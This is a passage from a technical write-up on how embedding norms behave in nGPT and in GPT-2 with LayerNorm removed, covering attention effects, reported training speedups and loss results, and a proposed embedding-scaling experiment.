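where $h_A$ is the attention output rescaled to norm 1, $\mathrm{Norm}$ divides a vector by its length, and $\alpha$ is a learned step size that starts at 0.05. (The model learns a separate $\alpha$ for each coordinate.) Learned scale factors take over other jobs that vector lengths do in an ordinary transformer, such as setting how confident the predictions can be.

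If an experimenter multiplies a token's vector $e$ by $m$ after the lookup, the first attention update gives it the direction of $(1-\alpha)\,m\,e + \alpha h_A$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $h_A$ at right angles to $e$, the vector turns by 3.0 degrees at $m = 1$, 0.3 degrees at $m = 10$ and 28 degrees at $m = 0.1$. A large $m$ therefore removes most of the effect of this first update, but later sublayers can turn the vector at the usual rate because the model resets its length to 1 after the update.

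Scaling a token's embedding by $m$ could disrupt neighbouring tokens more than the token itself. nGPT normalizes queries and keys, so the first layer's attention weights stay the same, but the token's value vector becomes $m$ times longer. Suppose the token receives 10 percent of a head's attention and all value vectors have length 1 before scaling. At $m = 10$, the token's contribution has length 1.0, while the other tokens together contribute at most 0.9. The scaled token then has the largest influence on the direction of that head's output.

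Loshchilov and colleagues found that nGPT models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters needed about 4, 10 and 20 times fewer training tokens than ordinary models at context lengths of 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Each step took 80 percent longer at 4,000 tokens and 60 percent longer at 8,000, so training was about 6 and 12 times faster overall at those lengths. nGPT also changes the weights, the attention and the update rule, so these results do not show how much of the speedup comes from the input norm.

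### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, went in the opposite direction and removed the step that discards length. They replaced each LayerNorm in GPT-2 with

$$g\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma} + b ,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is a fixed number, the average standard deviation at that layer, and no longer depends on the vector $x$.

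Replacing the normalization layers one at a time, with some fine-tuning after each, worked, but replacing them all at once ruined the model. An extra penalty encouraged hidden states at different positions to have similar standard deviations, so the model learned to keep its vectors at similar lengths without normalization layers. After 800 fine-tuning steps, GPT-2 XL with the layers replaced had a loss of 2.505 on text like its training data, compared with 2.480 for an ordinary GPT-2 XL with the same amount of fine-tuning and 2.557 for the original model.

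Scaling an embedding should have different effects in such a model. As in a post-norm model, a longer embedding lengthens the first layer's query, key and value and concentrates the token's attention on fewer positions. The feed-forward output also grows roughly in proportion to a large input. The updates therefore grow with the vector, and its direction can keep changing through the layers. But the values from other tokens stay the same size, so the token should still lose information about its context.

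The clearest difference should appear at the last position. Without a final normalization, making the hidden state ten times larger makes the logits about ten times larger. If the top two tokens' logits differ by 2, the odds between them are about 7 to 1. Scaling that difference to 20 raises the odds to nearly 500 million to 1. The final LayerNorm in the original GPT-2 prevents this.

One result from Baroni and colleagues may show the problem occurring naturally. On The Pile, a more varied text collection, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, although its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. A few sequences with extremely confident wrong predictions caused the high average. After the researchers removed sequences containing tokens absent from the fine-tuning data, the average fell to 2.40. Those tokens may have produced unusually long hidden states.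 Measuring the norms at those positions would confirm this or rule it out.

No published experiment appears to have rescaled individual input embeddings in nGPT or in GPT-2 without LayerNorm. The GPT-2 test would be easy to run because Baroni and colleagues released their models along with versions fine-tuned with LayerNorm. Doubling the last token's embedding should make predictions much more confident in the models without LayerNorm, but usually not in the models with it.
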